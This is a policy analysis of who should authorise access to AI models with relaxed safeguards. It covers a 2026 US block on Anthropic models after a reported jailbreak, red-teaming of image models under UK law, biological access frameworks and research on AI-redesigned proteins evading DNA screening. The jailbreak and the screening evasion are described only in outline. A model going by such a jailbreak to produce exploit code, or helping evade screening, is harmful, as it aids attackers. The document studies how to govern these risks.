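Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, under which particular answers count as controlled technology if someone needs them to build or use a regulated item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would then depend on showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. He notes that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June.

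If the critics are right, export law lets the government decide which of a developer's foreign employees may handle the weights, but not which customers may use the model. The government would need a new law to approve users, and the executive order does not give it that power.

### Two lists of approved customers

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, to roughly 20 customers, and Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for a limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials which partners were taking part. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes the customers as approved by the administration. OpenAI had not named any of the customers.

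Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, put the number of companies and institutions at more than 100. Many of them belonged to Project Glasswing, according to a source in Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*. If so, the government's list overlapped heavily with the one Anthropic had drawn up, and it isn't clear how much independent vetting officials did in two weeks.

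Lutnick explained why he eased the block but gave no criteria for who was on the list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and praised Anthropic's progress and its commitment to work with the government on releases. Those are reasons to trust Anthropic, but they don't explain why one bank or software firm got access and another didn't. Lutnick also kept the power to change the list at any time and to reimpose licensing, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*.

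John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." Her objection challenges the central point of the argument from democracy, because voters who cannot see the list or the criteria have little basis for holding officials to account.

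The second letter left Fable blocked, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. Officials had therefore cleared Mythos before Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. This odd-looking order follows from approving users. The government could list a hundred organisations that would use Mythos, but Fable was for the public, and officials who cannot vet the public have to rely on the safeguards.

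### The return of Fable and the unpublished framework

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. To make this possible, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Officials had pushed Anthropic towards more caution, and some of the burden fell on programmers and defenders who had done nothing wrong. Officials, like companies, can expect more blame for an attack than for thousands of false refusals.

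AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 became available again only to US organisations the federal government had approved. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. The company promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help with government tests, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks.

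Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. He noted that the bureau that stopped Fable was also allowing sales of high-end AI chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

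In August the government and several developers agreed on the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. The administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing. There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because adversaries could learn from a published test what officials worry about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. It is harder to see why the rules for becoming a trusted partner should be secret, since organisations that want to qualify cannot prepare for criteria they haven't seen.

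### Whether the government had good reasons

In his letter, Lutnick mentioned a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

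The officials used strong language, but their argument was reasonable. They had a report from a credible company about a model that Anthropic itself had called unusually dangerous without safeguards. By their account, the developer wouldn't withdraw it. Wrongly blocking the model would leave customers without a product for a few weeks, but a foreign service could use those weeks to break into important systems if the model stayed available.

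Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. It tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same. If so, the extra harm, *H* in the earlier formula, would have been close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others agreed with it.

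Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. In the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the block. He added that the block was about the dumbest thing an administration could do if it wanted to beat China. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he isn't a disinterested observer, but his technical point is specific and the government has not publicly rebutted it.

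OpenAI objected to the process. It agreed to the limited preview because it thought this was the quickest route to a wide release, but it didn't want government approval of users to become the "long-term default", arguing that this kept good tools from developers, companies, defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also wants to sell its models widely, but security teams outside the first 20 customers did have to wait.

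The known trigger for the block was a report from Amazon, not an intelligence service, and Anthropic received only verbal evidence before it had to act, though the government may also have had intelligence it couldn't reveal. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over the use of AI in war, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the block as vindication. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the decision was a security judgement or a grudge. Published criteria would have helped them judge.

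Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on the night of the block, that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair, based on technical facts and backed by law. Rozenshtein similarly wants Congress to set standards if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that, even under a better law, a government that decides who may use a hosted model would still depend on the company running it to monitor users, judge their intentions and cut off their access.

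### Joint review of Specialized Access

When Anthropic reformed its tiers in October 2026, it gave the government a smaller role, as a joint reviewer of applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic says an applicant must show that it has authority to test systems such as flight operating systems, power grids or the infrastructure that moves money between banks, and must describe what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

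Officials can contribute useful knowledge about applicants. An aviation regulator knows who runs which flight systems, and an intelligence agency may know that a small testing firm has a hidden foreign owner. The number of cases should also be manageable, because each approved organisation gets at most 25 users. Officials could spend a week on each applicant, which they could not do for everyone who wants help with malware.

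In its description of the programme, Anthropic doesn't name an agency or explain who decides if the company and the government disagree. Foreign applicants have an extra reason to hesitate. A European grid operator would have to let the US government examine its plans for attacking its own network, and those plans could reveal where the operator thinks it is weak. Some operators will accept this from an ally, but others may prefer an open-weight model.

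### The select agent programme

The United States has run a licence system for dangerous biological material since the early 2000s. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. By recent counts, more than 200 institutions are registered, down from nearly 300 in the mid-2010s, and several thousand people have permission to work with the agents.

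A laboratory that wants to study one of these agents must first register with the government, stating which agents it will hold, in which rooms, for what work and under which scientists. It appoints a "responsible official" who answers for compliance, and it writes plans for security, safety and emergencies. A registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit before the government grants or renews it, and they may also come unannounced.

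Each person who will have access then needs a security risk assessment. The FBI takes the person's fingerprints and searches criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. The law disqualifies some applicants, including people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and citizens of countries that the US lists as sponsors of terrorism who are not lawful permanent residents. Approval lasts up to three years. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately and get permission before sending an agent to another laboratory. Certain experiments, such as some that would make an agent resistant to drugs, need separate approval. Someone who knowingly holds an agent without registration can go to prison.

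The system assesses the material, the task, the person and the working conditions separately. Nothing comparable existed in June 2026. A virologist can read the list of agents and the grounds for disqualification before applying, and can appeal a refusal, whereas a company missing from Lutnick's annex had no published criteria to consult and no appeal process.

Still, the programme would not transfer easily to AI. Inspectors can check whether vials are missing from a freezer, but a user can copy a model's answer in a second without anything going missing. The programme also licenses people to possess organisms, not to read about them. A virologist can assess a paper on transmissibility without registering, so requiring registration to discuss the paper with an AI model would greatly extend state control over information. The FBI can vet a few thousand people, but not the many millions who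 use AI models. A licence might therefore suit something like Specialized Access, but it would be unworkable for ordinary malware analysis.

Developers could also use the results of the government's checks without asking it to approve AI users. A biology access scheme might accept proof of a current FBI assessment in place of some of its own vetting. This would be quick for laboratory scientists but would not help a statistician or policy adviser who never handles pathogens.

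### Bruce Ivins and the trusted insider

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins had legitimate access to the bacteria and had helped investigators analyse the evidence. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case. A National Academy of Sciences review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

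If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was the kind of person a government scheme would approve. He worked for the government, had decades of experience and had an excellent reason to handle anthrax. Neither a registry of laboratories nor a search of criminal records would have picked him out. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts read his medical records with a court's permission and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from holding a security clearance. The Army could have examined much of that history but hadn't, so it made little use of the state's advantage in information.

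Congress reacted to the letters long before investigators settled on Ivins as their suspect. Earlier rules had mainly controlled transfers of dangerous agents between laboratories. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 barred certain people from possessing these agents and introduced compulsory registration and FBI checks. The laws targeted outsiders and people with criminal records, and Ivins kept working with anthrax for years after they took effect.

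Changes aimed at insiders came later. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents and tighten security around them. Rules issued in 2012 put anthrax and other agents into a stricter category, Tier 1. Laboratories must now assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, keep assessing them afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report worrying behaviour. The government also cut how long an FBI approval can last from five years to three. It's hard to know how well these rules work, because attacks by laboratory insiders are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence that they do.

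Whoever authorises access to an AI model would face the same problem after approving someone, but might see more of what that person does. Investigators had to use door records to reconstruct Ivins's late nights alone in the laboratory years later. A developer that keeps conversations can read an approved user's questions the day the user asks them. The government can examine a person's past more thoroughly than a developer can, but if that past is clean, what the person does after approval matters more.

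### The nuclear-risk classifier

For some kinds of restricted content, only the state can determine what a model should withhold. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company and never saw a government file. A developer could not lawfully collect such secrets to find out what its model should block.

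Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. From 2024 the agency's experts tested whether Claude could give dangerous nuclear information. They then gave Anthropic indicators that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or arms control. Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier, which it described in August 2025. Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and the agency could not share classified documents, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier caught about 95% of the prompts concerning weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones.

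In real conversations, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of nuclear news from the Middle East, and Anthropic had to add a second check on groups of related conversations. The test on invented prompts probably made the classifier look better than it was. Outsiders also cannot check whether the secret knowledge behind the indicators is sound.

The agency supplied knowledge that Anthropic could not have obtained elsewhere, without approving any users. The state has less of an advantage in biology, because most of the dangerous knowledge in virology is already in journals and many of the people who understand it best work in universities. Officials judging the virologist's request would need to ask other virologists, who may well disagree, as they did over two bird flu papers in 2011.

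## The view that only the law can permit analysis of illegal material

Anthropic can let a customer study malware because Anthropic made the rule against it, and a hospital can let its analyst open the file because the hospital owns the computers. Neither can permit what the criminal law forbids. Making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime in the UK, and an employee who does so has no defence in the fact that the employer and the model's developer both agreed.

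Supporters think some material warrants this strictness. Malware does most of its harm when someone runs it, so a sample in a locked laboratory hurts nobody. But an image of child abuse harms the child again whenever someone copies or views it, even if they mean well. AI-generated images often show real children too, including known victims. Since even honest users would cause some harm, vetting out dishonest ones could not prevent all of it. Supporters conclude that only the legislature that banned everyone from holding the material can make exceptions.

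### The UK testing defence

The obvious way for a developer to test whether its image model can produce child abuse images is to ask it for one, but if the safeguards fail, the developer has committed a crime. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution for images they create during tests (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Most companies had therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

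Parliament dealt with this in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which apply throughout the UK. Under section 111, the Secretary of State may make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Testing means investigating whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. Both the Home Secretary and the Technology Secretary will be able to choose testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025).

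The offences listed in section 112 cover indecent photographs and other prohibited images of children, AI models built to create such images, paedophile manuals, obscene publications, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults created or shared without consent. An earlier version of the bill covered only child abuse images. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that ministers had widened the bill to include the adult material and advice on grooming.

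The list contains no terrorism offences, so it does not protect a developer that wants to test whether its model would write a bomb-making manual. Ministers can change the list by regulation, but they sought that power to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the minister set them. They may also let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and charge fees to recover the government's costs. They can make it a crime to break a condition, but one punishable only by a fine. However, a tester who went well beyond the authorisation would presumably lose the defence and also face charges for the underlying offences, some of which carry years in prison.

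Section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the regulations in draft, but Parliament has no vote on individual testers. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes the choice of testers as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and argues that ministers need to be able to add testers quickly. In practice, then, a minister chooses who may do the testing that the law permits. The minister must at least act within a published statute that defines the purpose and the offences, whereas the American officials who listed approved customers for Mythos 5 in June 2026 published no criteria. The Act doesn't contain criteria for choosing between applicants either, though the regulations could.

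A committee of the Scottish Parliament asked why Scottish ministers had no equivalent power, since Scotland could have legislated for its own defence. According to the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), the UK government answered that separate authorisers might set different criteria and safeguards, leaving testers unsure of the law, and that needing Scottish consent could cause delays. The minister must therefore consult Scotland but doesn't need its agreement. The committee was content with the power in principle, but pointed out that the two parliaments could have coordinated separate laws, as they often do.

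Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, giving ministers the power to make regulations. Testers have no defence until those regulations exist, and ministers appear not to have made any by early December. AISI expects the government to authorise a "small number" of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It is working with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions that would stop images leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing.

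The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model for creating child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the offence was not yet in force in late August. It could worry a developer that relaxes an image model's safeguards to test the worst it can do. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. But a factsheet doesn't bind a court, and the testing defence would be firmer protection because it can cover possession of such a model.

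### Whether testing should be compulsory

The government's main argument for the defence is that developers can't tell whether their safeguards work unless they can test them. Without testing, the authorities can only remove images that offenders have already made and shared. The government also cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

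Each report refers to a web page, which may hold many images. The number of AI images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The headline figure therefore overstated the growth in volume, but not in severity. The fall didn't last, as IWF (2026) reports finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

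Child-protection charities welcomed the defence, but Rani Govender, policy manager at the NSPCC, a children's charity, said that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to use the defence, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). Section 111 contains no such duty, so a developer can decline to test, and may do so to avoid learning something that would delay a release.

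The charity is right about the incentive, but requiring every developer to run its own tests would conflict with the plan to authorise only a few organisations. Many more people would create illegal images, and each new store of them could leak. Parliament could instead require developers to submit their models to one of the authorised testers. That would still do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which offenders can alter after release. AISI accepts that testing a model before release cannot fully prevent misuse, and has published separate guidance with Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, for developers and for the sites that host models.

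### The American law on testing

In September 2025, the United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child abuse images. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) set out the case for changing this. It drew largely on Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who had co-written a report on the subject that July. Pfefferkorn argues that companies may want to make their models safer but take a legal risk if they try, while offenders experiment freely.

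Many developers have tried to manage without direct tests. Thorn suggests that a model able to depict both children and naked adults can combine the two, so a developer might try removing one of them from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues used harmless images to test how well such filtering works. After they filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, the model could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary and doesn't show how often a filtered model would produce abuse images, but it suggests that a developer can't skip the test by assuming that filtering has worked.

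In 2024, companies including Meta and Microsoft also committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated abuse images. Anthropic said that its in-house experts do this work but did not explain how. Few companies discuss their methods, possibly because a detailed description could look like an admission of a crime. An engineer at Thorn told Mithani that its engineers would do more of this research if they could, but they don't know which parts are legally risky.

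Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possession, but this is of limited use to a company there because federal prosecutors could still bring charges under stricter federal law. Pfefferkorn therefore wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for testing. It would have to go further than the safe harbours researchers seek for lawful material, protecting testers from prison as well as from having their accounts closed.

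The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter that promises not to prosecute good-faith testers. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for security researchers who might otherwise be charged under the main federal hacking law. However, a later administration could withdraw such a promise, as President Trump revoked President Biden's executive orders on AI within days of taking office. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

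Critics fear that offenders would pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This would make posing as a tester harder, but it would leave out independent researchers, who may be the most likely to publish an embarrassing result. She has also met resistance in Congress from people who see any protection for testers as a favour to big technology companies.

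### Using a model to classify seized images

Suppose the police seize a laptop holding 100,000 pictures and want a model to pick out the illegal ones, so that officers don't have to look at every file. Sorting the pictures involves copying and examining existing images, whereas testing an image model may create new ones. Section 111 covers only tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, so the police need another legal basis for analysing the pictures.

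Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, someone who copies an indecent image of a child has a defence if this was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. British police keep a database of millions of known abuse files from past investigations. According to a UK government factsheet, border officers can scan a phone for matches in about 15 seconds without seeing the images. The scan misses anything that isn't in the database, including images of new victims. A model that could recognise unfamiliar images would help most with these.

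A company that hosts such a model would also receive copies of the pictures. It might argue that it was helping to investigate crime, but it would want a clear agreement with the police first. A police force could avoid sending the company copies by running the model on its own computers. A university researcher is in a weaker position. The law allows a "legitimate reason" as a defence to possessing abuse images but not to making them, and English courts treat copying a digital image as making one. Uploading a picture to a model could therefore be a more serious problem than having it.

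The testing defence doesn't help people who build detection software either, because software that only recognises images cannot create any. In Britain, these developers have to rely on the crime-prevention defence or work with an organisation that can handle the material. The BBC reported that the IWF is one of only a few bodies in the world licensed to search for it actively. According to Mithani, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children is the only group in the United States with federal authorisation to handle the images. When a detection model performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who can lawfully store and review the images.

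### The terrorism researcher and section 58

The researcher who wants a model to translate a captured manual has to consider section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused had any terrorist purpose, so the section can apply to a researcher who has a working manual on a laptop. A translation by the model would probably count as a further record.

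The accused has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. Parliament specified in 2019 that this includes acting for the purposes of academic research or journalism. Other excuses can succeed too, so an analyst at a charity or a think tank may also have a defence. But having no plans for an attack isn't enough. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a prisoner who collected information about explosives to annoy the prison staff had no reasonable excuse.

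Under section 58, researchers start work without first getting a certificate and explain their purpose if the police ask. Once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the prosecution. These rules make it unlikely that a court would convict a genuine academic, but they don't prevent an arrest.

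In 2008 police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda training manual he had downloaded from a US government website for his research. They held him for nearly a week before releasing him without charge, and in 2011 the force paid him £20,000 to settle his claim. Section 58 did not yet mention academic research. Its clearer wording today might lead officers to ask more questions before an arrest, but they would still have to find out whether the research was real.

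The developer's position is less certain than the researcher's, because a company that processes the manual on its servers is neither an academic nor a journalist. Section 58 also excuses people who had no reason to believe that a document contained such information, which would probably protect a developer whose customers upload millions of files it never reads. But a developer that runs a trusted access scheme for terrorism researchers knows what they are likely to upload, so it would have to argue that supporting their research is itself a reasonable excuse. A court might well agree, but a cautious company could decide that refusing is safer, and the researcher's defence would not oblige it to help.

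### Permission in advance and a defence afterwards

An authorised tester, like a laboratory registered to work with anthrax, knows before starting which activities are lawful. The tester can show the authorisation to an employer, an insurer or a cloud provider, who may otherwise refuse to take part. For an AI company, this advance assurance may matter more than the chance of acquittal, because few lawyers would advise a client to do something that looks like a serious crime and rely on a defence at trial.

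Only people the minister chooses get that certainty, and the minister can suspend it. British testers were also still waiting more than five months after section 111 came into force, while any researcher could rely on section 58's defence the day a manual arrived. A defence raised afterwards is also better suited to work that nobody foresaw. An authorisation to test one company's image model might not cover a video model released the following week, whereas a jury can consider any honest reason.

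A defence also leaves more risk when the accused must prove it than when they need only raise it and the prosecution must disprove it. For most of the new image offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the accused must prove a legitimate reason for possession. Courts can also be sceptical of such reasons. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer claimed to have kept child abuse images for research. The judges said courts should ask whether such a person was a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the material, and the lecturer's claim failed.

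The two approaches suit different material. Most of what a terrorism researcher reads is text that already exists, and requiring a licence to read it would give ministers a say over who may study their policies. People testing an image model may deliberately create new illegal images, and only a limited number of organisations need to do such testing, so it is reasonable to make them ask for permission first.

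Researchers who must rely on a legal defence can prepare it in advance. In 2012 Universities UK, which represents British universities, advised its members to keep security-sensitive material on secure servers and to have ethics committees register the research. A dated approval shows the police that the project existed before they asked about it, but it can't guarantee that a prosecutor or jury will accept the defence.

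## The view that independent reviewers should decide

Supporters of independent review want people who neither sell the model nor work for the government to decide who may use a model with relaxed safeguards. A university ethics committee that registers a terrorism researcher's project already does part of this job. It reads a description of the work, considers whether the purpose is sound and keeps a record of its decision.

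Supporters of independent review base much of their case on the faults of the other authorisers. Independent reviewers would have no commercial reason to favour a large customer, and they could publish their criteria, which the US government didn't do in June 2026. They could also weigh each applicant's purpose instead of relying on nationality.

One committee serving several developers would also see more cases than any single developer. It could notice when an applicant told two companies different stories, and it would find requests to study ransomware easier to judge after reviewing many of them. Specialists could judge requests in their own fields, such as virologists for virology and penetration testers for attack tools.

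Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign AI systems to access tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and rely on coarse thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies. An international standards organisation would publish the criteria for each tier and the evidence required to meet them. But the evaluation bodies they have in mind are national AI safety institutes, and Britain's AISI is part of the government, so the reviewers would be independent of developers but not of the state.

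### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a detailed plan for deciding who may use risky AI tools in biology. The plan, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), covers specialist tools that learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and then make predictions or designs. It sorts these tools into four levels of risk.

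A developer first considers how much the tool could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. Carter and Butchello suggest a higher level if the tool uses new laboratory data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. The level determines who may have the tool.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
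|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
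| 4, high | A model trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Hosting a tool lowers the required checks by one level. The host keeps control of the tool and can watch for unusual query patterns, block a request or ask the user to explain it. Carter and Butchello add that hosting can widen access, since a scientist without powerful computers or programming skills may get nothing useful from a download.

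The checks build on each other. To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a reviewer verifies an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the reviewer holds a video call or inspects a government ID, then looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. For a specific project, the reviewer examines grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

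Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than those many DNA-synthesis companies make when a customer orders a sequence resembling a pathogen's, which often include asking for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes the organism.

Carter and Butchello first held six interviews about particular cases with people who had run or considered managed access for biological data and tools. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. This is a sensible way to learn whether a scheme is workable, but nobody has tested whether the checks would stop a malicious applicant or how many honest applicants they would turn away.

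The framework doesn't require independent reviewers. A developer may check users itself or leave this to a platform that hosts tools from many developers. Carter and Butchello suggest that someone could set up a new, independent platform for this. They favour platforms because many academic developers lack the staff to check users of the riskier tools year after year.

### How the framework would treat the virologist

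A general chatbot falls outside NTI's framework. But suppose the virologist assessing the paper on viral spread wants to compare its results with a level 4 tool's predictions. To use a hosted version, they would show identification and a publication record and explain why they needed the tool. Refereeing should be a good enough reason, since Carter and Butchello want reviewers to accept peer review whenever possible. The virologist might first need the journal's permission to mention an unpublished manuscript.

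Downloading the tool would be harder, because an unpaid referee may have no grant or institutional project to show. Even so, the framework suits the referee better than OpenAI's biology programme, which accepts applications only from organisations.

Delay could still be a problem. Biohub, a research organisation that develops biological AI models, has its own form, *Request for Research Access*, for scientists who want to work with restricted keywords or sequences. *Request for Research Access* says that a review may take up to 30 days, by which time many journals would expect the referee's report.

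### Committees that release human genome data

A genome can reveal an unknown relative or someone's risk of disease, and removing the person's name doesn't reliably hide who they are. Research funders therefore keep much of this data in controlled databases, where data access committees decide who may use it. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) explains that these committees are usually independent commissions, so an individual researcher doesn't make the decision.

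The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, distributes genome data through a system called dbGaP. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* sets out how researchers apply for the data. The applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. They describe the planned research, and an official who can bind their institution co-signs the request. The committee responsible for the dataset then checks the plan against the limits on the dataset's use. It may ask for more information if the research might stigmatise a particular group.

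Approval lasts a year, and renewing it requires a progress report. If the committee rejects a request, it gives its reason, and the researcher can revise and resubmit the application. NIH describes no appeal to anyone outside the committee. The most common reasons for rejection include an inadequate ethics approval letter, a plan that doesn't match the permitted uses, and errors such as naming the wrong person as the signing official. An honest applicant can correct most of these faults.

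NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) specifies that federal employees review the requests, so the committees are independent of the applicants but not of the state. European arrangements vary more. *Access Governance for Biobanks*, a 2016 comparison, found committees both inside and outside the organisations whose data they controlled. A lawyer chaired UK Biobank's access subcommittee, while at LifeLines, a Dutch biobank, the reviewers were senior scientists. Some biobanks didn't publish their committee's membership, which made it hard for an applicant to spot a rival among the reviewers.

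In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) report a 2022 survey that asked 35 committee members from around the world how long their reviews usually took. About 36% said less than a week and 58% said at least two weeks, including 27% who said at least a month. Incomplete applications were the most common cause of delay.

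Applicants wait longer than these figures suggest, because they also have to prepare the request and obtain the data. In a 2014 survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, 37.5% of the 80 researchers who had used dbGaP said their first application took less than three months from start to finish, and another 37.5% said three to four months. NIH has changed its procedures since then, so current waits may be shorter.

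Some decisions also take much longer than the average. Dementias Platform UK, which forwards applications to the committees of many separate studies, set those committees a target of 28 days. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reported in 2020 that the median was 28 days but the mean was 40, so some committees must have taken far longer. The platform treats a project as closed if a committee hasn't replied within 200 days.

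The committees in the survey by Lawson and colleagues also worked quite differently. About 41% required unanimity, the same share decided by majority vote, and in 15% the chair made the final decision. Some members said their committee always read the original consent form, which records what DNA donors agreed to, while 12% said theirs never did. The survey found these differences in procedure, but it can't show how often one committee would approve an application that another would refuse, because the researchers didn't give several committees the same application. The sample was also small, and some of it came from a working group that three of the researchers led.

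### Microsoft's data on DNA screening

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening software no longer recognised them reliably. Four DNA companies helped to test and improve the software before the findings became public. Other scientists needed the details to check the work and build better screening, but those details could also help someone evade it.

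The study began at Microsoft, which arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, to control access to the sensitive material. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), a researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. If a committee of biosecurity experts approves the request, the researcher signs an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality and then receives the data.

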